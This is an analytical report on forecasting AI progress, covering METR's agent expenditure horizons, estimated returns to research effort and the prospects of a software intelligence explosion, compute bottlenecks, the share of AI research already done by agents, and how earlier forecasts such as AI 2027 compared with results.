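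The result is compatible with agents that cost 3% as much as people on tasks they can complete, because the same agents can be unable to do other tasks at any reasonable price. METR suggests that agents can find only some kinds of improvement, so they make quick gains at first and then run out of improvements to find. In these runs, they mostly adjusted numerical settings, while people more often contributed changes that would also help other models. Running the same agent twice would not double the gain if both runs found the same improvements.

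Several features of the test could distort the horizons. The starting record already included some work by AI, which left less for the agents to find, and METR doesn't know whether developers had trained their models on this contest. The agents also worked without human help, and a person assisted by an agent might do better than either alone.

An expenditure horizon exists only while an agent's returns diminish faster than a person's. If agents improve until people never overtake them at any budget, the curves will not cross. METR would then measure agents as it measures people, by how much they spend on each further 1% of improvement.

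## Progress per unit of research effort

Ideas for improving AI get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. Once AI systems do the research, progress could still accelerate without more chips or staff if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Central estimates range from about 0.8 to 1.9 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort. Changing what counts as research effort can move an estimate across the threshold of one doubling.

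### Research productivity

Economists measure research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that it was falling in nearly every field examined. In the best-known example, the number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but maintaining that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

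Progress per unit of research effort seems to be falling much faster in AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by the economist Karthik Tadepalli, estimates that staff numbers at the leading developers have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. If software efficiency grew at a constant rate over that time, efficiency growth per researcher fell by more than half each year.

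Such rapid hiring would almost certainly have lowered the ratio, so we can't infer from the fall what a large population of AI researchers could achieve. A better guide is how much efficiency rises each time the accumulated research effort doubles.

### Returns to research effort

The returns to research effort are the number of doublings of software efficiency per doubling of cumulative research effort. If doubling the effort quadruples efficiency, the returns are 2. Most estimates rest on a model that the economist Charles Jones developed for whole economies:

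growth rate of efficiency = constant × effort^λ ÷ efficiency^β

Here λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The returns are λ ÷ β. Researchers struggle to estimate λ and β separately, but if effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, their effects in the equation must cancel out. The returns are then a ratio of two observable rates:

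returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of effort

While people do the research, returns above one don't make progress accelerate on its own, because better software doesn't create more people. If AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, doubling efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. Progress slows if each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before, and accelerates if it takes 1.5 times as many.

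| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, tripling | Months | Papers needed, rising by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the returns are 0.63 and progress slows, because the difficulty grows faster than the workforce. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, the returns are 1.71 and progress accelerates. Each doubling takes 2^(1/returns − 1) times as long as the one before. With returns of 1.71, the model implies infinitely many doublings within eight months, so physical limits would eventually have to lower the returns. Eth and Davidson call such self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware a software intelligence explosion.

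Progress can be fast for a while even as it slows. With returns of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, for example, efficiency would rise about 30-fold in the first ten months.

### Efficiency and capability

In Jones's model, more researchers can substitute for better ones. Tadepalli objects that, if that were true, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore separates efficiency (the amount of research done per unit of inference compute on tasks AI can already perform) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can perform).

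Self-sustaining acceleration requires returns above one for both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

Tadepalli pools four efficiency estimates, each of which holds the task and performance level fixed. The growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 0.69 means doubling every year.

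| Estimate of efficiency growth | Rate per year | Yearly gain | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running open-weight models at a fixed GPQA Diamond score | 1.17 | 3.2× | 1/2 |
| Pretraining language models to a fixed loss | 0.99 | 2.7× | 1/6 |
| Training image classifiers to a fixed score | 0.92 | 2.5× | 1/6 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1.1× | 1/6 |
| Weighted average | 0.92 | 2.5× | |

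The inference estimate gets half the weight because the computation needed to run a model determines how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run. Dividing 0.92 by staff growth of 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07. The periods don't match, since the staff figure starts in late 2022 and the three training estimates go back to about 2012.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizons by assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. The share of work that AI can do then depends on how working hours are split between short and long tasks. Using 96 METR tasks that people completed, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Counting only the 46% of horizon growth that comes from software, Tadepalli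 gets capability returns of 3.45.

That figure is based on little data, although it looks safely above one. Only 15 of the 96 tasks take people more than four hours, and METR chose the tasks to test models, not to represent how AI researchers spend their time. Fitting the distribution to tasks longer than one hour, instead of four, would lower the capability returns to about 1.4.

### The 49% result

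Tadepalli drew random values for the six inputs 200,000 times and recorded how often the returns exceeded one.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The 49% is the share of draws that meet both conditions when the inputs come from ranges meant to span the published evidence. Tadepalli makes clear that it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. Other ranges or weights would give a different share.

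The figure also assumes that the model is correct. The model leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments and assumes that AI never takes over every research task. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count that only as an efficiency gain. It also holds chips and human staff fixed, whereas developers are adding both, so 49% isn't a forecast of whether AI progress will accelerate.

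The simulation is more useful for showing which input matters most. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth led to self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%.

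### What counts as research effort

The denominator matters too. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, count experiment compute as well as staff. They estimate from OpenAI's budget that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending, and that this spending grows at a continuous rate of 1.3, or 3.7-fold a year. Staff grows at 0.85. The combined growth rate is

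0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

Dividing the same efficiency growth by different measures of effort gives very different returns:

| What counts as research effort | Growth rate per year | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and experiment compute at leading developers | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Staff at leading developers | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | 4.4 |

If the first doubling takes a month and AI does all the research, ten doublings would take about 8 months with returns of 1.07 and about 25 months with returns of 0.80. In Tadepalli's simulation, fixing the denominator at 1.15 would reduce the share of draws with efficiency returns above one from 56% to about 29%.

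Tadepalli divides by staff growth alone, because the model concerns AI labour replacing human labour, and treats 1.15 as the top of the range. But if past progress also depended on running more experiments, this attributes to researchers gains that they couldn't have made without the extra compute. The lower figure therefore describes past progress at least as well.

There is also a reason to use the wider count of staff. Leading developers use ideas from universities and other companies, where research effort has probably grown more slowly than at the developers themselves. Ho and Whitfill point out that including that effort would raise the estimated returns, but they also note that outside ideas may be less useful because nobody has tested them at the scale of the largest models. The 4.4 is probably much too high, since it comes from giving someone at a small AI company the same weight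 as a researcher at OpenAI.

### Other published estimates

Estimates from other data also range from below one to above one. The next table includes two that Tadepalli cites, from Davidson and Houlden (2025) and Erdil and colleagues (2024).

| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
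| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1 to 4 |

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers. For language models, they counted papers on natural language processing, which leaves out ideas from other fields. The Transformer, for example, uses connections between layers that came from computer vision. When they measured effort by OpenAI's staff and compute instead, with efficiency growth of 1.1, they estimated returns of 0.96, about half the estimate based on papers.

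Computer chess has the lowest central estimate. It also has the best data on results, because ratings track chess programs year by year, while researchers have only one average growth rate for most other fields. But chess programs differ so much from language models that this estimate can't settle the question.

Eth and Davidson reached their range of 1 to 4 partly by judgement. They began with estimates for fields such as image recognition (1.4) and linear programming (1.1), then allowed up to a doubling for improvements after pretraining and another doubling for gains in capability. In Tadepalli's model, the second adjustment wouldn't be valid, because fast capability gains can't make up for slow efficiency gains. Eth and Davidson lowered their range to about 0.5 to 2 to allow for fixed hardware.

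### The experiment-compute bottleneck

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a vast AI workforce might spend most of its time waiting for experiments. Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter using a standard formula:

research input = labour^(1/3) × experiment compute^(2/3)

With compute fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research input by only 26%. This reduces the estimated returns to research effort to a third of their original value. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other estimates also fall below one, the threshold above which progress accelerates.

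Labour and compute may be even harder to substitute for each other than this formula assumes. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a version of the argument in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That limit rules out endless acceleration, but a decade of software progress would still take only about four months.

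The evidence on whether research labour can substitute for compute is contradictory. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute if the elasticity is above one, but extra labour is useless without extra compute if it is zero. They estimated 2.58 when they counted all research compute, and −0.10, indistinguishable from zero, when they assumed that experiments must keep pace with the size of the largest models. Whether labour can replace compute therefore depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

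There is reason to think small experiments are often informative about large models. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. If better software makes training twice as efficient, the same chips can also run twice as many experiments that reach a given level of capability. AI researchers could also catch more bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear.

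But results from small models don't always hold in large ones. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, is quoted by Epoch AI saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If every important idea has to be tested at close to the size of the largest training run, better software won't let developers run more of these tests, because they will use the compute it saves to train a larger model.

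Training time is a separate obstacle to acceleration because the largest runs take months. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay acceleration more than prevent it. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer could finish a run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute.

### Gains that need larger training runs

The numerator may also be too high, because it probably includes gains that came from scaling up the Transformer rather than from new research. Those gains would stop if compute stopped growing, as it is assumed to do in a software intelligence explosion.

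Tadepalli allows for this by including the growth rate of 0.09, which excludes gains that depend on scale. Dropping that rate from the pool would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 1.26, while using it alone would lower them to 0.10. The 0.10 figure is too pessimistic, because inventing the Transformer also took research and the 0.09 rate omits most gains from better data and post-training. The gap between 0.10 and 1.26 is still far wider than any uncertainty about staff numbers.

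Fixed hardware could also make new ideas harder to find. Eth and Davidson suggest that each increase in compute gave researchers new easy improvements that work only at the larger scale. AI researchers with a fixed set of chips would eventually use up the easy improvements available at that scale.

Epoch AI's Anson Ho sees reason to revise the estimates upwards, because most are based on software efficiency growing about 3× a year and Ho's best guess is 10×. Ho expects this to raise the returns several-fold, but the formula above gives only about a doubling if research effort is unchanged. Ho still thinks compute bottlenecks will probably prevent extreme acceleration, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year of automating AI research at about 15%. If most progress comes from better data, the bottleneck could be weaker, because AI might create better practice tasks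 without larger training runs.

### How much research AI already does

All these estimates assume that people did nearly all the research during the period they cover, which was roughly true until recently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked.

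Nobody knows how many human workdays an agent-workday is worth. Agents multiply OpenAI's research labour by 4.1 if it is worth one, and by 1.3 if it is worth a tenth. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that agents did very little high-level planning. Experiments per researcher have reached a record, but OpenAI's compute has also grown, so agents don't account for all of the increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures.

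Leaving the work of AI agents out of research effort would overstate the returns to that effort. Suppose efficiency doubles 0.8 times for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If people double that effort and agents add enough work to double it again, efficiency rises by 1.6 doublings. An analyst who counts only people would see one doubling of effort and report returns of 1.6 instead of 0.8. The analyst would then predict self-sustaining acceleration, when the true returns imply that the acceleration would fade.

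Counting every agent hour as a human hour could cause the opposite error. If most of that time went into work of little value, measured research effort would grow too fast and the returns would look too low. Estimates based on 2026 data will therefore need a measure of what agents contribute as well as how long they run.

Researchers also disagree about how much extra labour speeds up progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to AI. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate. Its author guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast, and reports that a model from the AI Futures Project,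 a forecasting group, implies about eight times. Ho and Whitfill's formula also gives a factor of eight for doubling research input when compute is fixed.

METR later assessed that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. This fits the lower figures better, unless the productivity gain had grown enormously in the meantime. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to Cotra, Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

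Even a confirmed doubling wouldn't show that the returns exceed one. AI assistance can raise research input once and double the pace of progress, but the pace then falls again as ideas keep getting harder to find. In a note published by METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the feedback loop. They list several bottlenecks that could cut an acceleration short, but don't find the evidence for any of them strong enough to rule out a long and rapid one.

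Experiments could provide better evidence. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. That would show directly how much progress a larger workforce can make without more chips. Developers could also publish more of the data they already have. Anthropic, for example, has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it released only totals, so Tadepalli couldn't use the ratings.

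## Which measures predict future capability

Release date has predicted frontier capability a year ahead about as well as any input has. This works as long as compute, spending and research effort keep growing as before. Forecasting what would happen if their growth changed is much harder, because it requires knowing how much of the past progress each input caused. The inputs rose together so steadily that researchers can hardly separate their effects.

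### Compute and time rose together

Take the made-up frontier from earlier, which gains 10.8 index points a year while its training compute grows 4× a year. An analyst who doesn't know the causes might fit this equation to it:

index = a + b × years + c × log10(training compute)

Here b is the gain that comes with time alone, for example from better methods, and c is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. On the log10 scale, compute grows by 0.602 a year, so every pair of values with b + 0.602c = 10.8 fits the history perfectly. Three such pairs give very different forecasts:

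| Explanation of past progress | b | c | Points per year if compute grows 4× | If it grows 2× | If it stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 10.8 | 0 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Both (the true values) | 4.8 | 10 | 10.8 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| Compute only | 0 | 17.9 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 0 |

Only models whose compute departs from the trend help the analyst choose between the rows. Suppose the analyst has ten frontier models, each about 1.26 times above or below the compute trend, and the index has a typical error of 2 points. The standard error of c is then 2 ÷ (√10 × 0.1), or 6.3. If the true value of c is 10, the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 22, which includes the values of c in all three rows. If each model were instead ten times above or below the trend, the interval would be about 9 to 11.

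Real data are worse, because we often don't know both a model's compute and its capability. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 selected models released up to August 2026. Only seven had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight models had compute estimates but no time horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed models had no compute estimate, including every closed model from 2026.

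*One Capability or Many?* (2026) studied why scores on different benchmarks rise together, and also found that compute explained little beyond release date. Among 58 models with known compute, adjusting for release date reduced the main capability factor's share of common variation by 16.5 percentage points, while adjusting for both date and compute reduced it by only 9.3 points. These figures are imprecise, and in the study's main sample the effect of date was indistinguishable from zero.

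The year after GPT-4.5 is a partial natural experiment. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that by February 2026 no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5's, though they are very unsure of this. The best ECI score still kept rising by about 15 points a year. If they are right, the "compute only" row is wrong when compute means the size of the largest training run, but it could still be right when compute means a developer's total, which kept growing and also includes experiments and reinforcement learning.

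### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues get around the problem by assuming how compute leads to progress. In their model, a time horizon depends only on effective compute, and software efficiency improves only through experiments that use compute. Ideas get harder to find, so efficiency settles into growing at a fixed multiple, r, of the growth in experiment compute. If training and experiments also take constant shares of research and development (R&D) compute, then

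growth of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of R&D compute

where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant too. The model therefore predicts that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of horizons.

In a check, a single slope fitted to the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families explained 91% of the variation that remained after each family was given its own starting level on each benchmark. Correcting for how far each model's balance of size and data was from the ideal raised this to 95%. The estimated γ is 0.454, so ten times the compute with unchanged methods makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The check supports a constant γ, but it can't show that software progress depends on compute, because methods don't change within a family.

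Tadepalli used these results in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* to divide past growth in horizons between software and compute. At continuous growth rates of 1.27 a year for software efficiency and 1.50 for training compute, software's share is 1.27 ÷ 2.77, or 46%. The confidence interval for software efficiency implies a range of 31% to 71%, and two other methods give 40% and 52%.

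In Whitfill and colleagues' model, none of the growth would last long if compute stopped growing, including the 46% from software, because the software gains also come from growing compute. The next table shows how much this dependence matters if horizons double every seven months and the growth rate of compute halves.

| What drives software progress | Fall in horizon growth | New doubling time |
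|---|---|---|
| Neither compute nor anything that slows with it | 27% | 9.6 months |
| Experiment compute and staff, with staff growth unchanged | about 45% | 12.7 months |
| Experiment compute only | 50% | 14 months |

The first row uses half of the 54% that Tadepalli attributes to compute. The second is a rough calculation by Whitfill and colleagues, who assumed that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year.

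OpenAI projects that growth in its compute spending will stay near the past trend until about 2028 and then slow. In a forecast based on these projections, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If the doubling time goes from 7 months to 14, a milestone that was two doublings away when the slowdown began arrives 14 months late, and a milestone that was six doublings away arrives 42 months late. The flattening among the largest models could make the delays longer. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed γ to fall as compute grows, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

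The model assumes that extra researchers, human or AI, are no use without more compute, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. METR's assessment of Anthropic is some evidence against this assumption, since faster growth in training compute didn't explain the company's acceleration. The assumption could still hold if compute for experiments grew faster.

The four-year delay also depends on the slower trend from which the forecast began. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and a working month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings beyond that. At METR's rate since 2023, one doubling every 131 days, models would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown starts. That extrapolation goes far beyond what METR's tasks can measure.

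### Tests on models the forecasters had not used

A fairer test of a measure is to leave some models out of the fit and predict their scores, because a measure that fits past data well may still predict poorly. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this test to 77 open base models from 21 families. It reduced their standard benchmark scores to three principal components, which are weighted combinations of the scores that capture as much of the variation as possible. The first component, a measure of general capability, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and all three together captured about 97%.

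Within a model family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but some families got much more capability from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues therefore predicted performance on harder tasks from the components instead of from compute. They fitted S-curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of 30 models trained with more. On tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly with scale, the components predicted the larger models' scores much more accurately than training compute did. The team published its fitted curves in May 2024, and the curves remained accurate for 20 more models collected by September, including the largest Llama 3.1 model.

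These observational scaling laws predict a model's score on one test from its scores on others. Their components can be calculated only after someone has trained the model and run the standard benchmarks on it. Forecasting a model that nobody has built requires an input known in advance, such as its release date or planned compute.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared the two kinds of predictor on 38 models and six benchmarks. They repeatedly fitted curves to earlier models and predicted the performance of later ones, either directly or through an intermediate score. The intermediate score was either the first principal component or Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer. The table gives root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

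| Predictor | Error, all models | Error, frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component, measured | 6.8 | – |
| Elo, measured | 8.0 | – |
| Training compute | 10.2 | 11.9 |
| Release date | 14.6 | 12.5 |
| Compute, then principal component | – | 10.5 |
| Compute, then Elo | – | 19.7 |
| Date, then principal component | – | 8.2 |
| Date, then Elo | – | 9.5 |

Across all models, compute predicts capability better than release date does, because developers release large and small models at the same time. Among frontier models, that advantage nearly disappears, and release date predicts better once an intermediate score is included. This is probably because release date reflects better methods as well as larger training runs. But there were few frontier models, and some test periods lasted only two months, so a difference of two points could be due to chance.

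Forecasts that extrapolate capability from the date can also stay fairly accurate for a while after methods change. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their capability scores from September 2024, which they chose because reasoning models were about to appear, and the trend slightly underestimated scores over the following year. But such errors grow over time. By Epoch AI's later estimates, a forecaster who expected 6 ECI points a year when the frontier was gaining 14 would be 8 points too low after one year and 16 after two.

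Once a new model exists, a few of its test results are very informative about the rest. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the scores of 27 recent models, using only results from earlier models and some of each model's own scores. The median error fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of that fall is automatic, because the median includes the known scores as predictions with zero error. For a model with 25 scores, ten of them known, the median is the third-smallest of the 15 real errors.

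Loss is easier to forecast than benchmark scores. *Meta Models* (2026) reports a loss forecast for a large training run by Marin, an open model-development project. The forecasters used four smaller runs and five early measurements from the large one, and finalized the forecast on 25 August 2026, when the large run was less than 4% complete. Over the next 14 measurements, the forecast's average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for Marin's own scaling law. Without the five early measurements, the same method's error was 0.079, worse than the scaling law's. The run crashed about 15% of the way through, so the forecast of its final loss remains untested.

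None of these results tests whether loss predicts the capability of later models. Ivanov's equation with loss and release date explained 90% of the variation in ECI scores, but across the same 19 models it was fitted to.

Effective compute is hard to test fairly as a predictor of capability because researchers often infer software efficiency from capability. Ruan and colleagues, for example, express each model's capability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. That number predicts scores well because it is calculated from scores. A fair test would require forecasting the growth of software efficiency first, then checking the capability it implies against actual results. Pimpale and colleagues' compute measure corrects for an inefficient balance between model size and data, but not for better methods.

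### How earlier forecasts turned out

We can compare forecasts directly with results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems. Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts on release date and Elo. The actual scores come from Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

| Forecast | For | Predicted best score | Actual best score |
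|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| AI 2025 forecasting survey | End of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| Pimpale and colleagues | January 2026 | 87% | 81% (end of 2025) |

All three were too high. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low, because it didn't account for the new reasoning models using more inference compute. They also predicted 54% for models in a simple setup without special tuning. Checking that prediction requires running later models in the same setup.

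Extending the older trend in time horizons gave forecasts that were too low. Whitfill and colleagues' baseline forecast is a one-month horizon in 2029. At one doubling every seven months, that implies a horizon of roughly two to five hours in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Straight-line forecasts also depend on the period used to fit the trend. Ho and colleagues, writing within weeks of Whitfill and colleagues, extended the trend in capability scores and forecast a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their trend implies that horizons grow 7.6-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold for a seven-month doubling time.

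Part of any apparent error in an old forecast may come from changes to the test's tasks. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both the old and new versions of its task suite. The fitted slope on a logarithmic scale was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a fourfold difference between two models on the old version would be about 5.3-fold on the new one.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027 more broadly. They estimated that progress across its numerical predictions for 2025 had reached about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to 75% with data up to July 2026. Such a grade can depend heavily on what counts as the forecast. METR's 80% time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

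The group has since greatly changed its forecasts of when AI would take over AI research. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.

By August the group had doubts about using time horizons for this forecast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added forecasts based on revenue and on coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes a company's engineers). To extrapolate uplift, they subtract 1 and estimate how often the remainder doubles. An uplift of 1.5 has a remainder of 0.5, so one doubling raises the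 uplift to 2.

In November the group made a much larger change. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with roughly 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

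All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, whose earlier forecast was the soonest, had given even odds that one would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

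Several simple extrapolations in the November update give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 across only those simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. That estimate is the least reliable of these, because those futures were very unlikely under the model, and Lifland and colleagues had not established why the model was wrong.

METR's estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the overall acceleration were only 1.3-fold. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be about 1.2-fold, and in that case the August model might not have been far wrong. Independent evidence would help, but two forecasts that agree may rely on the same measurements, since METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative findings in Costa's audit.

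### Matching the measure to the forecast

The price of a fixed capability is most useful for forecasting how widely people will use an ability that already exists. The faster the price falls, the sooner a job becomes cheap enough for wide use, as in Epoch AI's example of copying a web application.

The price studies by Epoch AI and by Gundlach and colleagues don't test whether falling prices predict adoption, because they track prices and scores, not the number of users. A test would need to compare adoption across tasks whose prices fell at different rates. Poor reliability and the cost of checking the work could delay adoption even after the price has fallen far enough.

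Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for such evidence. Respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated the best SWE-bench Verified score but underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. A respondent who had known the benchmark result in advance might have lowered their revenue forecast, making it less accurate.

The cost of running the best available model is the better guide to affordability. If that cost rises 3-fold a year, a budget that pays for 1,000 tasks this year will pay for 333 next year. If it rises 18-fold, the same budget will pay for 56. These rates are the low and high ends of Gundlach and colleagues' rough estimates, so they are a weak basis for forecasting the price of any particular service. They also don't show how many customers would settle for a cheaper model.

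For developers, the corresponding figure is the cost of research and training, which helps to forecast when compute growth must slow. The delays that Whitfill and colleagues forecast depend on OpenAI's spending projections, so they would shrink if revenue allowed the company to spend more. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly above the $18 billion given in AI 2027, but one year of revenue can't confirm a projection that runs to 2030.

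Effective compute is the best measure for forecasting frontier capability when the growth of inputs changes, because it includes both larger training runs and better methods. Using it requires separate forecasts of physical compute and software efficiency, and an estimate of how software efficiency depends on physical compute. Whitfill and colleagues treat this dependence as strict, but that has not yet been properly tested, since the slowdown in OpenAI's projections starts only around 2028. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments with randomly assigned compute budgets, which could test it sooner.
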